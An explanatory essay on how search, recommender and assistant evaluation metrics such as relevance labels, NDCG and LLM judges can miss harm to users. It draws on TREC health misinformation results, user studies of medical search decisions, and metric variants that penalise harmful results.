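# Why metrics of relevance and helpfulness miss harm to users

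## What these metrics score and what counts as harm

Developers of search engines, recommender systems and AI assistants use metrics to compare versions of their products. A metric computes a number from a system's output and from labels or signals about that output. Search metrics usually score relevance, or how well a page matches what the person was looking for. Recommendation metrics usually score engagement, such as clicks or time spent. Assistant metrics score helpfulness, as rated by people or other models. None of these metrics directly measures whether the person ended up better off.

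Suppose someone who has just scalded an arm searches for "put ice on a burn". The top result is fluent and on topic, but it recommends ice. In UW Health's *The right way to treat burns* (2017), Angela Gibson, a surgeon who treats burns, explains that ice "makes you feel better" but can deepen the burn because it narrows the blood vessels. She says cool water is fine. The UK NHS page *Burns and scalds*, last reviewed in March 2026, recommends holding the burn under a cool running tap for 20 minutes, as soon as possible.

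The query comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a long-running series of search evaluations at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). TREC ran a track on health misinformation from 2019 to 2022. *Overview of the TREC 2021 Health Misinformation Track*, by Clarke, Maistro and Smucker, describes how the organisers wrote 50 questions about treatments for the 2021 round and labelled each treatment helpful or unhelpful based on a credible source. They labelled ice on a burn unhelpful, based on the article quoting Gibson. In a collection of over a billion English web pages, assessors found at least one that got this question wrong.

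### Offline and online evaluation

The score of the ice page depends on the kind of test. In offline evaluation, evaluators fix a set of queries and a collection of documents, have people label how well documents answer each query, and store the labels. Any number of systems can then run the same queries and receive a score without live users. The librarian Cyril Cleverdon pioneered this method in experiments that began at Cranfield, England, in the 1950s, and TREC built on it from 1992. In its instructions to assessors for the misinformation track, TREC (2021) reserved the top grade, "very useful", for pages that specifically address the question, whether or not the information is wrong or could harm the searcher. Pages that recommend ice and pages that warn against it both qualify.

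Online evaluation measures how live users behave. In an A/B test, a company randomly assigns visitors to two versions of a system and compares their average behavior, such as whether they click, how long they stay and whether they search again. The log can look the same for the person with the scalded arm, who clicks on the page recommending ice, reads it and goes to the freezer, as for someone who reads the right advice and goes to the tap.

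Recommenders work without a query and choose items based largely on what people have watched, read or bought before. Their developers can test them offline, against records of past behaviour, or online. An assistant writes its own answer, and a person or another language model usually grades it on reading it. Like the search result, a short video of home remedies or a confident paragraph from an assistant is scored before anyone knows how the burn healed.

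### Harm as a comparison

A user suffers harm when he or she ends up worse off than under a stated alternative, such as a different output or none. Write *u(s)* for how well off the user is after what the system showed, and *u(a)* for how well off the same user would have been under alternative *a*. Then

harm = max(0, *u(a)* − *u(s)*).

The zero matters, because it stops one user's benefit from cancelling another user's loss when an evaluator adds up the harm.

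Judging harm is difficult mostly because the answer depends on which alternative an action is compared with. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) defines harm relative to a default action, which need not be "do nothing". The paper discusses a patient who dies after a treatment but would have died without it. The treatment did not harm the patient compared with no treatment, but it may have done so compared with some other treatment. Similarly, ice is worse for the scalded arm than cool water, but whether it is also worse than leaving the arm alone depends on how far the ice deepens the burn.

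A harder case is a page so vague that the reader does nothing. The reader is worse off than with good advice, but "harm" may seem too strong a word. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) treats the distinction between harming and failing to benefit as one of the central problems in defining harm. In one of its examples, Batman keeps a set of golf clubs that he would otherwise have given to Robin. Under a simple counterfactual account, this counts as harm, which seems wrong. But if Batman is a professional golfer, and Robin has been his reliable caddy for years and has received a new set of clubs at the start of every season, then Batman plausibly harms Robin by keeping the clubs, because receiving them is now the default.

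People can equally dispute what users are entitled to expect of a search engine. Someone who thinks it owes them sound first aid will count the vague page as harmful, while someone who thinks it owes them a list of matching pages will not. The comparison in the formula cannot settle that dispute, but it does require anyone who alleges harm to name the alternative. In evaluation, the obvious alternative is usually the other system under test.

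Harm to users is separate from misuse and from harm to society. When a fraudster gets an assistant to draft a convincing phishing email, the fraudster is a satisfied user and the harm falls on whoever opens the email. Bad health advice might reduce society's trust in doctors even if no particular reader could point to a loss. A system could pass every test for misuse and societal harm and still harm a well-meaning user.

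### The equal-labels argument

The case against relevance and helpfulness metrics rests on a short piece of logic. Suppose a system answers a query with pages *d₁* to *dₖ*, and each page carries a label *ℓ(d)*. The metric is some function of those labels,

*M* = *f*(*ℓ(d₁)*, …, *ℓ(dₖ)*),

which evaluators then average over queries. If two systems earn the same labels at every rank on every query, they must get the same score, whatever happened to their users afterwards. Online, the same holds with recorded signals in place of labels. Swap the ice page for an equally direct page that recommends cool water, and both carry the label "very useful". The score does not move.

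This is logically indisputable, but it proves rather little, since every measurement discards something. The important question is whether systems that score alike differ much in the harm they risk. The misinformation track is a good place to check, because its assessors labelled a page's usefulness separately from the direction of its advice.

NIST's *Results* page for 2021 covers 71 runs, each consisting of one system's rankings for the whole set of questions. It scores each run on the usefulness labels alone with normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), a standard metric that credits useful pages and gives less weight to those further down. It also gives the share of incorrect pages in the top ten and the run's compatibility with harmful pages, which measures how closely the ranking resembles one that puts the most harmful pages first. Lower is better on these last two measures. NIST's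 *Health Misinformation Track results* for 2022 give the same measures for one run in the last pair below, and NIST reports the other run in that pair in the same form.

| Year | Run | NDCG on usefulness | Incorrect pages in top ten | Compatibility with harmful pages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | mt5 | 0.634 | 31% | 0.153 |
| 2021 | vera_mdt5_0.95 | 0.631 | 11% | 0.065 |
| 2021 | WatSMC-CAL | 0.593 | 25% | 0.167 |
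| 2021 | WatSMC-CALQAAll | 0.592 | 14% | 0.080 |
| 2022 | hm22.vera_mt5 | 0.734 | 15% | 0.116 |
| 2022 | hm22_ref_neg.mdt5 | 0.731 | 28% | 0.245 |

On usefulness, mt5 scores slightly higher than vera_mdt5_0.95, but its top ten contains nearly three times as many incorrect pages. The runs in these pairs have nearly equal scores but not identical labels, so they are imperfect examples of the argument. The safer run in each 2021 pair also relied on the organisers' verdict on each treatment, which an ordinary search engine doesn't have.

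The 2022 pair is cleaner in that respect because both runs were automatic and used only the question. The worse run's scores and the "neg" in its name suggest that the team deliberately reversed its system's predicted answers. If so, a ranking that favoured wrong answers scored less than 0.003 lower on usefulness than one that favoured right answers.

In 2021, the run with the highest usefulness NDCG of all 71, mdt5, also had the highest compatibility with harmful pages. The two scores do not have to rise together, as the table shows, but a system that gets better at finding pages that address the question will also find more pages that address it wrongly, unless something prevents it. Clarke and colleagues report that a plain keyword search scored 0.122 for compatibility with helpful pages and 0.144 for compatibility with harmful ones. The more sophisticated mt5 scored higher on both, at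 0.195 and 0.153.

Consequences can drop out of a score at four places:

- **The question put to the judge.** TREC asked whether a searcher would find the page useful. Searchers may be unable to tell correct information from incorrect, as TREC itself warns on the track's website, and can waste money or endanger their health on information they found useful.
- **The number scale.** A judge who knows that the ice page is dangerous may have no grade below zero to give it, and zero is also the grade for a page about ice hockey.
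- **The signals recorded.** A log holds the click and the reading time. The burn deepens in the kitchen.
- **The averaging.** A thousand people who got a quick, correct answer can outweigh the dozen who ended up at a clinic.

### The reply that labels are a choice

A defender of metrics can fairly reply that evaluators leave out harm by their choice of labels, since the definition of a metric doesn't limit what a label may record. Evaluators could ask whether the page is correct, allow negative scores, phone the searcher a week later, and report results for the worst-off users alongside the average. They could even make the label the harm itself, as defined by the formula above. Two systems with the same labels would then have done the same harm, so the equal-labels argument would no longer apply.

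The misinformation track strongly supports the reply, because its organisers did choose differently. The 2021 assessors recorded how useful each page was and, for useful pages, whether they supported or discouraged the treatment and how credible they were. The organisers combined these labels with their own verdict on the treatment to create a preference order from 12 (very useful, correct, excellent credibility) to −3 (incorrect, excellent credibility), with useless pages at 0. The useless page about ice hockey therefore ranks above the incorrect page that recommends ice, and incorrect pages rank lower the more credible they are. In *Overview of the TREC 2022 Health Misinformation Track*, Clarke, Maistro and colleagues dropped credibility from the order but kept useless pages above incorrect ones, and put very useful, incorrect pages last.

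Systems could also do well on the new scores. The best 2021 runs scored about 0.298 for helpful pages and 0.040 for harmful ones, better on both counts than a ranking that people had assembled by searching for correct pages (0.264 and 0.055). Those runs used the organisers' verdicts. No team had the verdicts in 2022, but the best automatic run still scored 0.350 and 0.089, compared with 0.199 and 0.149 for keyword search. Systems scored on both measures could therefore reduce harmful results without giving up helpful ones.

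The extra labels made more work for assessors. In 2021 NIST's assessors ran out of time after 35 of the 50 questions, and Clarke and colleagues list the finer credibility scale among the possible reasons. Somebody also had to decide the right answer to every question in advance. That is manageable for fifty questions about treatments, but much harder for everything people type into a search engine, or when a user asks an assistant whether to leave a job.

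The track assigns harm labels to pages without observing how searchers actually treat a burn. TREC says the task rests on "the assumption that correct information can better lead people to make correct decisions". Suppose one page suggests a wrapped cold pack for a minute and another suggests holding the arm in ice for an hour. Both support the treatment, so they get the same label if they are equally useful and credible. The equal-labels argument therefore applies to the harm labels too.

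This leaves a narrower disagreement than the one at the start, since both sides can accept the logic and agree that better labels catch more harm. The structural view, in its most defensible form, is that any label cheap and quick enough for routine use has to be assigned before the consequences are known. Such labels will therefore keep missing harm that comes late, happens off screen, or appears only in comparison with an alternative nobody tried. The choice view is that evaluators could get adequate labels now and have mostly not asked for them. Evidence from search, recommenders and assistants favours the structural view if metrics built to catch harm keep missing it, and the choice view if modest changes to the labels are enough to expose the harm and reduce it.

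## What judges of relevance are asked, and what they are not asked

Judges of relevance have usually been asked whether a page deals with the searcher's topic, not whether reading it would leave the searcher better off. Researchers debated the second question in the 1970s, then mostly left it out of their tests.

### How a test collection is built

A test collection consists of the documents, queries (which TREC calls topics) and relevance judgements used in an offline test. The judgements are stored in a plain text file. In NIST's sample, each line gives a topic number, a document identifier, and a 1 if the document is relevant or a 0 if it is not.

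Nobody can read millions of documents for every topic, so organisers use pooling, which Ellen Voorhees of NIST describes in her slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*. Each participating system returns its top 1,000 documents for a topic. The organisers merge the top 100 from every system, remove duplicates and sort the rest by document number, so the assessor can't tell how highly any system ranked a document. The assessor reads only this pool, and the scoring treats all other documents as irrelevant.

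According to NIST's *Data* (2000), assessors were to imagine writing a report on the topic and to judge a document relevant if they would use any information from it, however little. A long page of home remedies with one line about icing burns would count as relevant, and an assessor might even want that line as an example of bad advice. This standard suits people who gather everything on a subject and weigh it afterwards, but not someone looking for help with a scalded arm.

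Newer collections often use grades instead of a yes or no. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) describes a widely used collection from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, which has 43 topics and four grades from "non-relevant" to "perfectly relevant". The extra grades record finer differences in how well a passage answers the query, but not what happens to a reader who acts on the passage.

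### Cooper and Soergel

William Cooper argued in *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness* (1973) that a user's own estimate of what a system's output was worth to him would be a near-ideal measure, if anyone could quantify it properly. In *On selecting a measure of retrieval effectiveness part II*, published later that year, he suggested measuring that worth by the dollars users would have paid to use the system.

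Cooper knew that this was impractical. He proposed instead to judge each practical measure by the plausibility of the assumptions linking it to the ideal one, and to run experiments to see how closely the two agreed. On this view, relevance could still serve as a proxy, but someone would have to show that it tracked value.

A dollar scale can in principle measure harm, since people might pay to avoid a bad result, but only if they know it was bad. The person with the scalded arm has just found a quick, confident answer recommending ice, and ice on a burn feels good. If asked right away, they would probably put a positive price on the page. A week later they might name a lower price, if they connect the slow healing with the ice.

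Dagobert Soergel attacked the proposal on about this point in *Is user satisfaction a hobgoblin?* (1976), arguing that the better measure of utility is how much the system improves the user's performance of a task. Cooper had held that recall, the share of all relevant documents that a system finds, was not by itself a meaningful measure of performance. Soergel concluded from his own measure that recall was unimportant or even harmful in many searches and vital in others.

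One good page is enough for a person with a burn, and fifty more would only waste time. A doctor checking whether a drug has ever caused a rare reaction may need the single report that a shorter list leaves out. The doctor may be just as satisfied without that report, because they don't know it exists.

Soergel's standard is much closer to the definition of harm as a comparison, since "improvement" means doing better than one would have done otherwise. It also takes a lot of work to apply. Evaluators need a task with a checkable outcome, people to attempt it, and a fresh attempt for every new system, because a participant who has learned the answer can't be used to test the next one.

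### Why practice settled on topical relevance

Relevance judgements have none of these drawbacks, and researchers can reuse them for decades. Voorhees says that laboratory tests cost less than studies of users, give experimenters more control and make it easier to diagnose why one system beats another. She acknowledges that gaining these advantages means reducing relevance to topical similarity, and she lists "topical similarity is not utility" among the standard objections.

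She answers that a test collection exists to compare systems, so it succeeds if it predicts which of two approaches will work better. She notes that many techniques developed in the laboratory later improved systems in real use. The online textbook section *A broader perspective* also acknowledges that formal measures stand "at some distance from our ultimate interest in measures of human utility". It then treats utility as each user's satisfaction, which is Cooper's standard, not Soergel's.

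The tradition's best evidence is that the ranking of systems barely changes when different people judge relevance. Parry and colleagues had eight retrieval researchers judge the 2019 collection again, with two assigned to each topic. The old and new grades had an overlap of only 0.15, where 1 would mean identical grading. But the old and new system rankings had a Kendall's tau of about 0.9, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

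One of the worst disagreements was over a medical query about the types of dysarthria, a speech disorder, that come with cerebral palsy. One assessor pictured a sibling of someone with the condition, worried about the future, while another pictured a reader who already knew the medical terms and wanted only the connection between the two conditions. Their grades agreed little more than would be expected by chance.

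This is reassuring about assessors, but it has little bearing on harm. Assessors' individual quirks tend to cancel out across many topics because they point in different directions, but an omission that every assessor shares does not. Neither assessor of the dysarthria query had to consider whether the sibling might come away believing something false. Replacing the assessors tests how much the scores depend on who answers the question, but leaves the question unchanged. To test the question itself, somebody has to compare the labels with what readers go on to do.

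### What people decided after searching

Pogacar, Ghenai and colleagues (2017), in *The Positive and Negative Influence of Search Results on People's Decisions*, ran roughly the experiment that Soergel's standard calls for. They asked 60 students at the University of Waterloo about ten medical treatments each, such as whether melatonin helps with jet lag or cinnamon helps with diabetes. Participants could answer that the treatment helps, that it does not help, or that the evidence is inconclusive. Five of the treatments worked and five did not, according to Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of the clinical evidence.

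Participants answered questions about two of the ten treatments without seeing any search results. For the other eight, they saw a page of ten results and could open as many as they liked, but could not run a new search. The researchers constructed these pages so that either eight of the ten results were correct about the treatment or eight were incorrect, and the first correct result was at rank 1 or rank 3. Every participant completed each condition twice, and the design rotated the treatments evenly through the conditions.

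Pogacar and colleagues counted a decision as harmful if it was the opposite of the truth. They always counted "inconclusive" as wrong but never as harmful, reasoning that a person who chose it would keep looking.

| Search results shown | First correct result | Correct decisions | Harmful decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly incorrect | Rank 3 | 23% | 41% |
| Mostly incorrect | Rank 1 | 23% | 35% |
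| None | – | 43% | 20% |
| Mostly correct | Rank 3 | 59% | 13% |
| Mostly correct | Rank 1 | 70% | 6% |

Mostly incorrect search results lowered participants' accuracy from 43% with no search to 23%, while mostly correct results raised it to 65%. The effect of this bias in the results was highly statistically significant. The effect of rank was not significant, although it came close for harmful decisions (p = 0.06).

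The study is unusually useful here because its no-search condition provides the comparison that any claim of harm needs. If accuracy falls by 20 percentage points, then in roughly a fifth of cases or more, people got wrong what they would have got right without search results. Whether those errors count as harm in the full sense depends on the consequences of a false belief about a treatment, which the experiment didn't test because no participant took one.

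The researchers picked all 158 of their documents because they bore on whether a treatment works. An assessor following NIST's report-writing test would presumably have marked all ten results relevant on both the good and the bad pages. Any metric computed from those labels would then have scored the two kinds of page equally, even though their users' accuracy differed by 42 points.

Some treatments departed from the average pattern. Half the participants who judged cinnamon unaided were right that it does not help with diabetes, but none were right after seeing mostly incorrect results, and only 38% were after seeing mostly correct ones. Caffeine does help with asthma, and accuracy rose from 8% unaided to 25% after mostly incorrect results. Pogacar and colleagues suggest that people who start with a false belief may learn something even from the two correct pages in those results. Each unaided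 figure for a single treatment is based on only 12 answers, so the individual cases are less reliable than the overall result.

Knowing something about the treatment gave people some protection against incorrect results. Among people who saw mostly incorrect results, those who said they knew the treatment well were right 34% of the time, compared with 20% for the rest. The 34% is still below the 43% for people who saw no results, although that difference could be due to chance.

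It is unclear how far this carries over to real searching, because the participants were mostly young, had nothing at stake and could not try a second query. Someone with a real diagnosis might read more carefully, or more hopefully. The proportion of bad results was perhaps less artificial than it looks. Pogacar and colleagues cite White and Hassan's finding that about 81% of a major search engine's top ten results on medical treatments reported that the treatment helps. A similar mix for a treatment that doesn't help would be close to the rigged pages. But that figure averages over treatments that work and treatments that don't, so the results for useless ones could well be more accurate.

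Abualsaud and Smucker (2019), in *Exposure and Order Effects of Misinformation on Health Search Decisions*, analyzed the click records of the same 60 people. Those who spent more of their time on correct information made fewer harmful decisions. Decisions were also more strongly associated with the last page people clicked than with the first. When results were mostly incorrect, people whose last click was on a correct page made the right decision 41% of the time, compared with 18% for those whose last click was on an incorrect page. For the first click, the figures were 29% and 21%. When results were mostly correct, the gap was 15 points for the last click and 9 for the first.

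The last page read may therefore influence the decision most. But participants chose which pages to open, and a person who already believes that cinnamon works may stop reading after finding a page that supports that belief. Abualsaud and Smucker raise this possibility but could not rule it out, because participants in the original study were not asked about their prior beliefs.

If the order effect is real, it is a problem for any scheme that labels pages one at a time. Voorhees lists among the assumptions of test collections that the relevance of one document is independent of the others. But the damage done by the page recommending ice may depend on whether the reader opens the page about cool water next, and a label on a single page can't capture that, even if the label is about harm.

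In 22 cases, participants saw a page of mostly incorrect search results and answered without clicking on anything, and 55% of those answers were harmful. The titles and snippets may have been enough to mislead them, but people who don't click may also have already held firm, mistaken beliefs.

Pogacar and colleagues concluded that an incorrect document should perhaps have a negative gain, rather than the zero that existing measures gave it. Two of them, Clarke and Smucker, later helped organise the TREC misinformation track, which put the idea into practice.

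### Google's raters

Google, which runs the largest known programme of search ratings, already asks its raters about harm. Luis Rijo reports in *Explaining Search Quality Rater Guidelines* (2026) that Google's current manual for raters dates from September 2025 and is 182 pages long. In 2023, Google put the number of raters at about 16,000, all employed by outside vendors. The raters score results on two scales.

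The first scale, Page Quality, runs from Lowest to Highest and does not depend on the query. Raters consider whether the page achieves its purpose and whether its author and site are trustworthy. They automatically rate a page Lowest if its purpose is harmful or deceptive. The second scale, Needs Met, runs from Fails to Meet to Fully Meets and measures how well the result serves the person who typed the query.

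Google's second scale does partly account for harm. Its *General Guidelines* (2025) instruct raters to give Fails to Meet to harmfully misleading or untrustworthy content unless the user is clearly looking for it. In one example, an article that appears for the query "symptoms of dehydration" is on topic, but Google classes it as unhelpful because it shows no sign of medical expertise and could mislead or harm readers. A Google rater who recognised the advice to ice a burn as dangerous should likewise give that page the lowest grade, whereas TREC's 2021 assessors could give it the highest.

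Google makes one exception, for queries that clearly name a particular website. That site gets a Fully Meets rating even if it is a scam, because Google holds that people may search for any site they like. In this case, Google has explicitly chosen to put what searchers want ahead of their welfare.

All this supports the reply that leaving out harm is a choice of labels. Google asks raters the question in many languages, and Rijo cites the company's own count of 719,326 search quality tests in 2023, along with 124,942 experiments in which raters compared results with and without a proposed change. Google can also revise the question when it likes. In March 2024, it made significant factual inaccuracies a mark of an untrustworthy page. The latest edition added examples, but Google told Search Engine Land that it had not changed the guidance on rating (*Google updates search quality raters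 guidelines adding AI Overview examples*, 2025).

But the scales still leave out a good deal about harm. On Needs Met, a dangerous page gets the lowest grade, Fails to Meet, and so does a merely irrelevant one, such as a page about tooth loss in pike shown to a parent asking about a five-year-old's teeth. Only the Page Quality rating can distinguish the two. Raters are also generally not doctors. Google tells them to check the facts, but much of what they assess is expertise, reputation and trustworthiness, which are proxies for accuracy. They might miss outdated burn advice on a respected site.

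Google then combines ratings of individual results into a single figure, called "information satisfaction", for a large sample of queries. Pandu Nayak, then its vice president of search, testified in 2023 that this figure runs from 0 to 100 and that losing Wikipedia entirely would lower it by about half a point. Like TREC's assessors, the raters finish their work before any searcher acts on the page. Google's programme shows that it is practical for a company to ask raters about harm, but it doesn't measure how many searchers avoid harm as a result.

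### Language models as judges

Assessors are the main expense of a test collection, and researchers increasingly use large language models (LLMs) instead. *Jev-as-a-Judge for Brazilian Portuguese Information Retrieval* (2026) summarises the main results. Thomas and colleagues found that LLMs could label documents about as well as TREC's judges and much better than crowd workers. Upadhyay and colleagues found that LLM labels rank systems in nearly the same order as human labels, though the match was weaker on individual topics. *LLMs as Assessors* (2026) cites Kendall's tau values of 0.8 and above for the agreement between such rankings.

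Agreement on individual documents is lower. *TRUE* (2025), which tests a method for generating labels with LLMs, reports a Cohen's kappa of roughly 0.20 to 0.45 against human labels of relevance and usefulness, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement between humans can be similarly low. When Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to a yes or no, their human assessors' kappa against the original assessors was only about 0.3.

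System rankings can also match well when the labels behind them are poor. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) tried several ways of filling in the gaps in a small set of human judgements, one of which was to label every remaining document irrelevant. The labels from this method agreed with the human ones less often than chance would predict, yet the resulting order of systems still had a correlation of 0.70 with the true order on precision and recall over the top 50 results.

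The usual checks on these judges don't detect harm. As *LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (2025) points out, most studies measure whether the model agrees with human labels or ranks systems similarly. *NormasTCU* (2026), a study of a Brazilian Portuguese collection, runs both checks. Suppose the human labels record only whether a page addresses the query. A model that gives full marks to the page recommending ice for a burn then passes, while one that marks the page down because ice can deepen a burn is counted as wrong, and its developers have a reason to adjust the prompt until it stops. A model that agrees closely with human labels reproduces their omissions, and in this case pursuing agreement would remove a judgement that was better than the assessors' own.

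The same models could make better labels much cheaper. Once a model is reading each page, also asking it whether the advice is correct adds little to the cost. That weakens the most practical objection to the choice view, that assessors run out of time. But developers would still need human labels of correctness to check the model's answers, and few collections have them. *Evaluating the Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Adversarial Evidence* (2025), a study of health questions, used TREC's 2020 and 2021 misinformation collections because it found no others that paired each query with both helpful and harmful documents judged for usefulness, correctness and credibility. Anyone who wants to know whether an LLM judge can spot dangerous advice about mortgages or house wiring would probably have to start by paying people who know those subjects to label examples.

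## How NDCG treats a harmful result

Even if an assessor labels the page that recommends ice as harmful, that label can affect a system's score only through the formula that turns labels into a number. The standard formula in search, normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), normally gives a harmful page the same number as an irrelevant one. If the assessor has also labelled the page useful, NDCG gives it credit.

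### From gains to NDCG

In *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance*, Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) observe that highly relevant documents are worth more to readers than marginally relevant ones, and that a document far down a ranked list is worth less because readers are less likely to look at it. NDCG turns these two observations into a score in three steps.

The first step replaces each document with its grade, from 3 (high value) to 0 (no value). For example, a ranking of ten documents might become the list 3, 2, 3, 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 0. The cumulated gain is the running total of these grades. In this example, it is 16 after the tenth document.

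The second step reduces each grade according to its rank. Järvelin and Kekäläinen divide by the logarithm of the rank, because some people do read on and dividing by the rank itself would be too severe. With base 2, a document at rank 1,024 contributes a tenth of its grade. The logarithm of 1 is zero, so they leave the first document's grade unchanged. The second document also keeps its full grade, because log₂ 2 is 1. The total at rank ten falls from 16 to 9.61. This discounted total is called the discounted cumulative gain, or DCG.

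The third step adjusts for some queries having more good documents than others. It divides the DCG by the highest DCG any ranking could reach, which comes from putting all the 3s first, then the 2s, then the 1s. In the example, that maximum is 11.83 at rank ten, so the ranking's NDCG is 9.61 / 11.83, or 0.81.

Later researchers usually add 1 to the rank before taking the logarithm, so that the discount begins at the second document. If *gᵢ* is the gain of the document at rank *i*, the usual form is

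DCG = Σ *gᵢ* / log₂(*i* + 1), and NDCG = DCG / ideal DCG.

The first three documents then keep 1, 0.631 and 0.5 of their gain.

If the lowest possible grade is zero, for "no value", adding a document to the end of the results can raise the DCG or leave it unchanged, but can never lower it. This is reasonable for a newspaper archive like the one Järvelin and Kekäläinen used in their tests, where an irrelevant article wastes some time at worst. But someone searching for how to treat a burn could follow bad advice and make the injury worse, and DCG would score that result no lower than a useless one.

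NDCG's designers knew of an older measure, satisfaction–frustration–total, that counted irrelevant documents against a system. They describe this ability to punish as a strong feature, but they objected that the measure assumes every system retrieves the same documents and doesn't discount for rank. They were therefore familiar with subtracting for bad results when they designed NDCG, although the older measure subtracted for irrelevance, not for harm.

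### Why tools set negative gains to zero

A search engine might show the person with the scalded arm three pages: a correct page recommending cool water (gain 2), an irrelevant page about ice hockey (gain 0) and a harmful page recommending ice (gain −2). The best order is correct, irrelevant, harmful, with a DCG of 2 + 0 − 1 = 1.00. Moving the harmful page up to second place lowers the DCG to 2 − 1.26 + 0 = 0.74, so the signed gains work as they should in this case.

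NDCG divides a ranking's DCG by the ideal DCG, and the result is supposed to lie between 0 and 1. But the order harmful, irrelevant, correct has a DCG of −1.00, and the ideal DCG is 1.00, so its NDCG is −1.

The problem gets worse if a second harmful page replaces the irrelevant one. The best available order now has a DCG of −0.26 and the worst has −2.26. Dividing each by the ideal of −0.26 gives 1 for the best order and 8.6 for the worst, so the system that puts both harmful pages on top scores far higher. When the ideal DCG is close to zero, the ratio can be arbitrarily large, whether positive or negative, and one such query can dominate the average across all queries.

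Widely used software sets negative labels to zero, probably to keep NDCG scores between 0 and 1, as Gienapp and colleagues suggest in *The Impact of Negative Relevance Judgments on NDCG* (2020). This discards the information in those labels. They point out that spam then scores the same as a page nobody has judged, since unjudged pages also count as zero by default.

When the harmful page's gain is set to zero, both orders that begin with the correct page score exactly 1, whether the harmful page comes second or third. Putting the correct page second scores 0.63, whether the harmful page or the ice hockey page comes first. The dangerous advice therefore lowers the score only when it pushes the correct page down.

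TREC's own web track is an example of this loss. From 2010 to 2014 its assessors could give pages negative labels, but the official metric turned those labels into zeros. Carmel, Cohen and colleagues note in *IR Evaluation and Learning in the Presence of Forbidden Documents* (2022) that participants therefore had no encouragement to filter out such pages.

### Keeping the penalty

Gienapp and colleagues propose a simple repair, called min-max normalisation. It compares a ranking with both the best and the worst possible orders of the same documents:

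min-max NDCG = (DCG − worst DCG) / (best DCG − worst DCG).

The worst order now scores 0 and the best scores 1, even if both totals are negative. In the three-page example, the worst total is −1.00 and the best is 1.00, so putting the correct page first, the harmful page second and the irrelevant page third scores (0.74 + 1) / 2 = 0.87. Gienapp and colleagues found that this version was more reliable and stable than zeroing, without losing statistical power.

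Min-max normalisation assumes that the system shows every document, which is strange when some are harmful. A system that shows only the correct page has a DCG of 2 and a score of 1.5, which is again outside the range from 0 to 1. If the only available document is harmful, the formula gives 0 whether the system shows or hides it.

Carmel and colleagues, who worked at Amazon on problems such as ranking product reviews while removing spam, fixed this with a measure called NDCGf. It takes the best and worst totals over all the lists a system could have returned, including shorter ones. The best list leaves out every page with a negative gain, and the worst leaves out every page with a positive one. In the example, these totals are 2 and −2.

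| Pages shown, in order | NDCG with zeroing | Signed DCG | Min-max NDCG | NDCGf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, irrelevant, harmful | 1 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Correct, harmful, irrelevant | 1 | 0.74 | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Harmful, correct, irrelevant | 0.63 | −0.74 | 0.13 | 0.32 |
| Correct only | 1 | 2.00 | 1.50 | 1 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Only NDCGf stays in range and scores the list a careful librarian would choose higher than every other list in the table. It also scores an empty list at 0.50, higher than a list that opens with the harmful page. With two harmful pages and one correct one, an empty list scores 0.62, while the best ordering of all three pages scores 0.57. Carmel and colleagues suggest using the empty list's score to measure how much filtering a query needs. If a collection has no harmful pages, NDCGf reduces to ordinary NDCG.

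All this strongly suggests that omitting harm is a choice. The fix takes a few lines of code and has been available for years.

The formula does not determine how large the penalty should be. Suppose one system shows only the correct page, and another shows two correct pages followed by the harmful one. The second system has the higher DCG if the harmful page has a gain of −2 (2.26 against 2), but the lower DCG if that gain is −3 (1.76 against 2). Someone has to decide how much good advice makes up for one piece of dangerous advice, and that depends on what the advice is about. A single total also lets benefits cancel losses, which the zero in the definition of harm was meant to prevent.

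### When the harmful page counts as useful

These repairs all require harmful results to have negative labels, but an assessor who judges only usefulness can give the ice page the highest grade, as TREC's 2021 instructions allowed.

If the ice page has a gain of 2, the same as the correct page, both orders that put these two pages first score 1, including the one that starts with the ice page. Moving the ice page below the ice hockey page lowers the score to 0.92, and removing it lowers the score to 0.61. A developer who makes the search engine safer by removing the page will see its NDCG fall by more than a third, and may well conclude that the change was a mistake.

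Combining usefulness and correctness into one label doesn't necessarily solve this. *Principled Multi-Aspect Evaluation Measures of Rankings* (Maistro, Chaves Lima and colleagues, 2021) presents a general method for combining them. It treats each document's labels as coordinates and ranks documents by how close they are to a perfect document. It also requires that a document with labels at least as good as another's on every aspect rank at least as high.

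In their worked example, Maistro and colleagues assume that irrelevant documents are "not correct", since they contain no information on the topic. The ice page is also not correct, but it is more relevant than the page about ice hockey, so it must rank at least as high. With one common way of measuring distance, a highly relevant but incorrect page even ranks above a marginally relevant, partially correct one.

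The problem is that irrelevant and incorrect pages share a label for correctness. It disappears if irrelevant pages get a neutral grade, above "incorrect". Neither kind of page is then better on every aspect, so the evaluators can decide which they prefer. The TREC misinformation track explicitly chose to place useless pages above incorrect ones. But the mistake is easy to make by accident. Maistro and colleagues had thought hard about how to combine relevance with correctness, and in their example a wrong page still never ranks below an irrelevant one.

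### Scoring harm separately

Another approach is to keep the score for good results and add a separate score for bad ones. Frolov and Oseledets (2016) did this for film recommendations in *Fifty Shades of Ratings*. They observed that if a user liked three of ten recommended films, standard metrics give the list the same score whether the user disliked the other seven or had never rated them.

Their second score, discounted cumulative loss, adds up the disliked films in a list and gives more weight to those near the top. With *r* for the user's rating of a disliked film and *n* for its rank, it is equivalent to

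DCL = Σ (1 − 2^(−*r*)) / log₂(*n* + 1).

Frolov and Oseledets then divide the loss by its value for an ideal order, and lower scores are better. When a recommender knew only one film that a user disliked, recommending the most popular films did very well on NDCG and the other standard metrics, but it had a high loss because it put disliked films near the top. Frolov and Oseledets's own model had a low loss but also a low NDCG, which they attribute to the model recommending films that the users had not rated.

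If *r* in the formula is an ordinary star rating, a one-star film at the top of the list adds 0.5 to the loss and a three-star film adds 0.875. The film the user disliked most therefore adds the least, unless the ratings are recoded so that higher numbers mean stronger dislike. Even then, no film can add more than 1, however bad it is. Dislike is also only loosely related to harm, since people can enjoy things that are bad for them.

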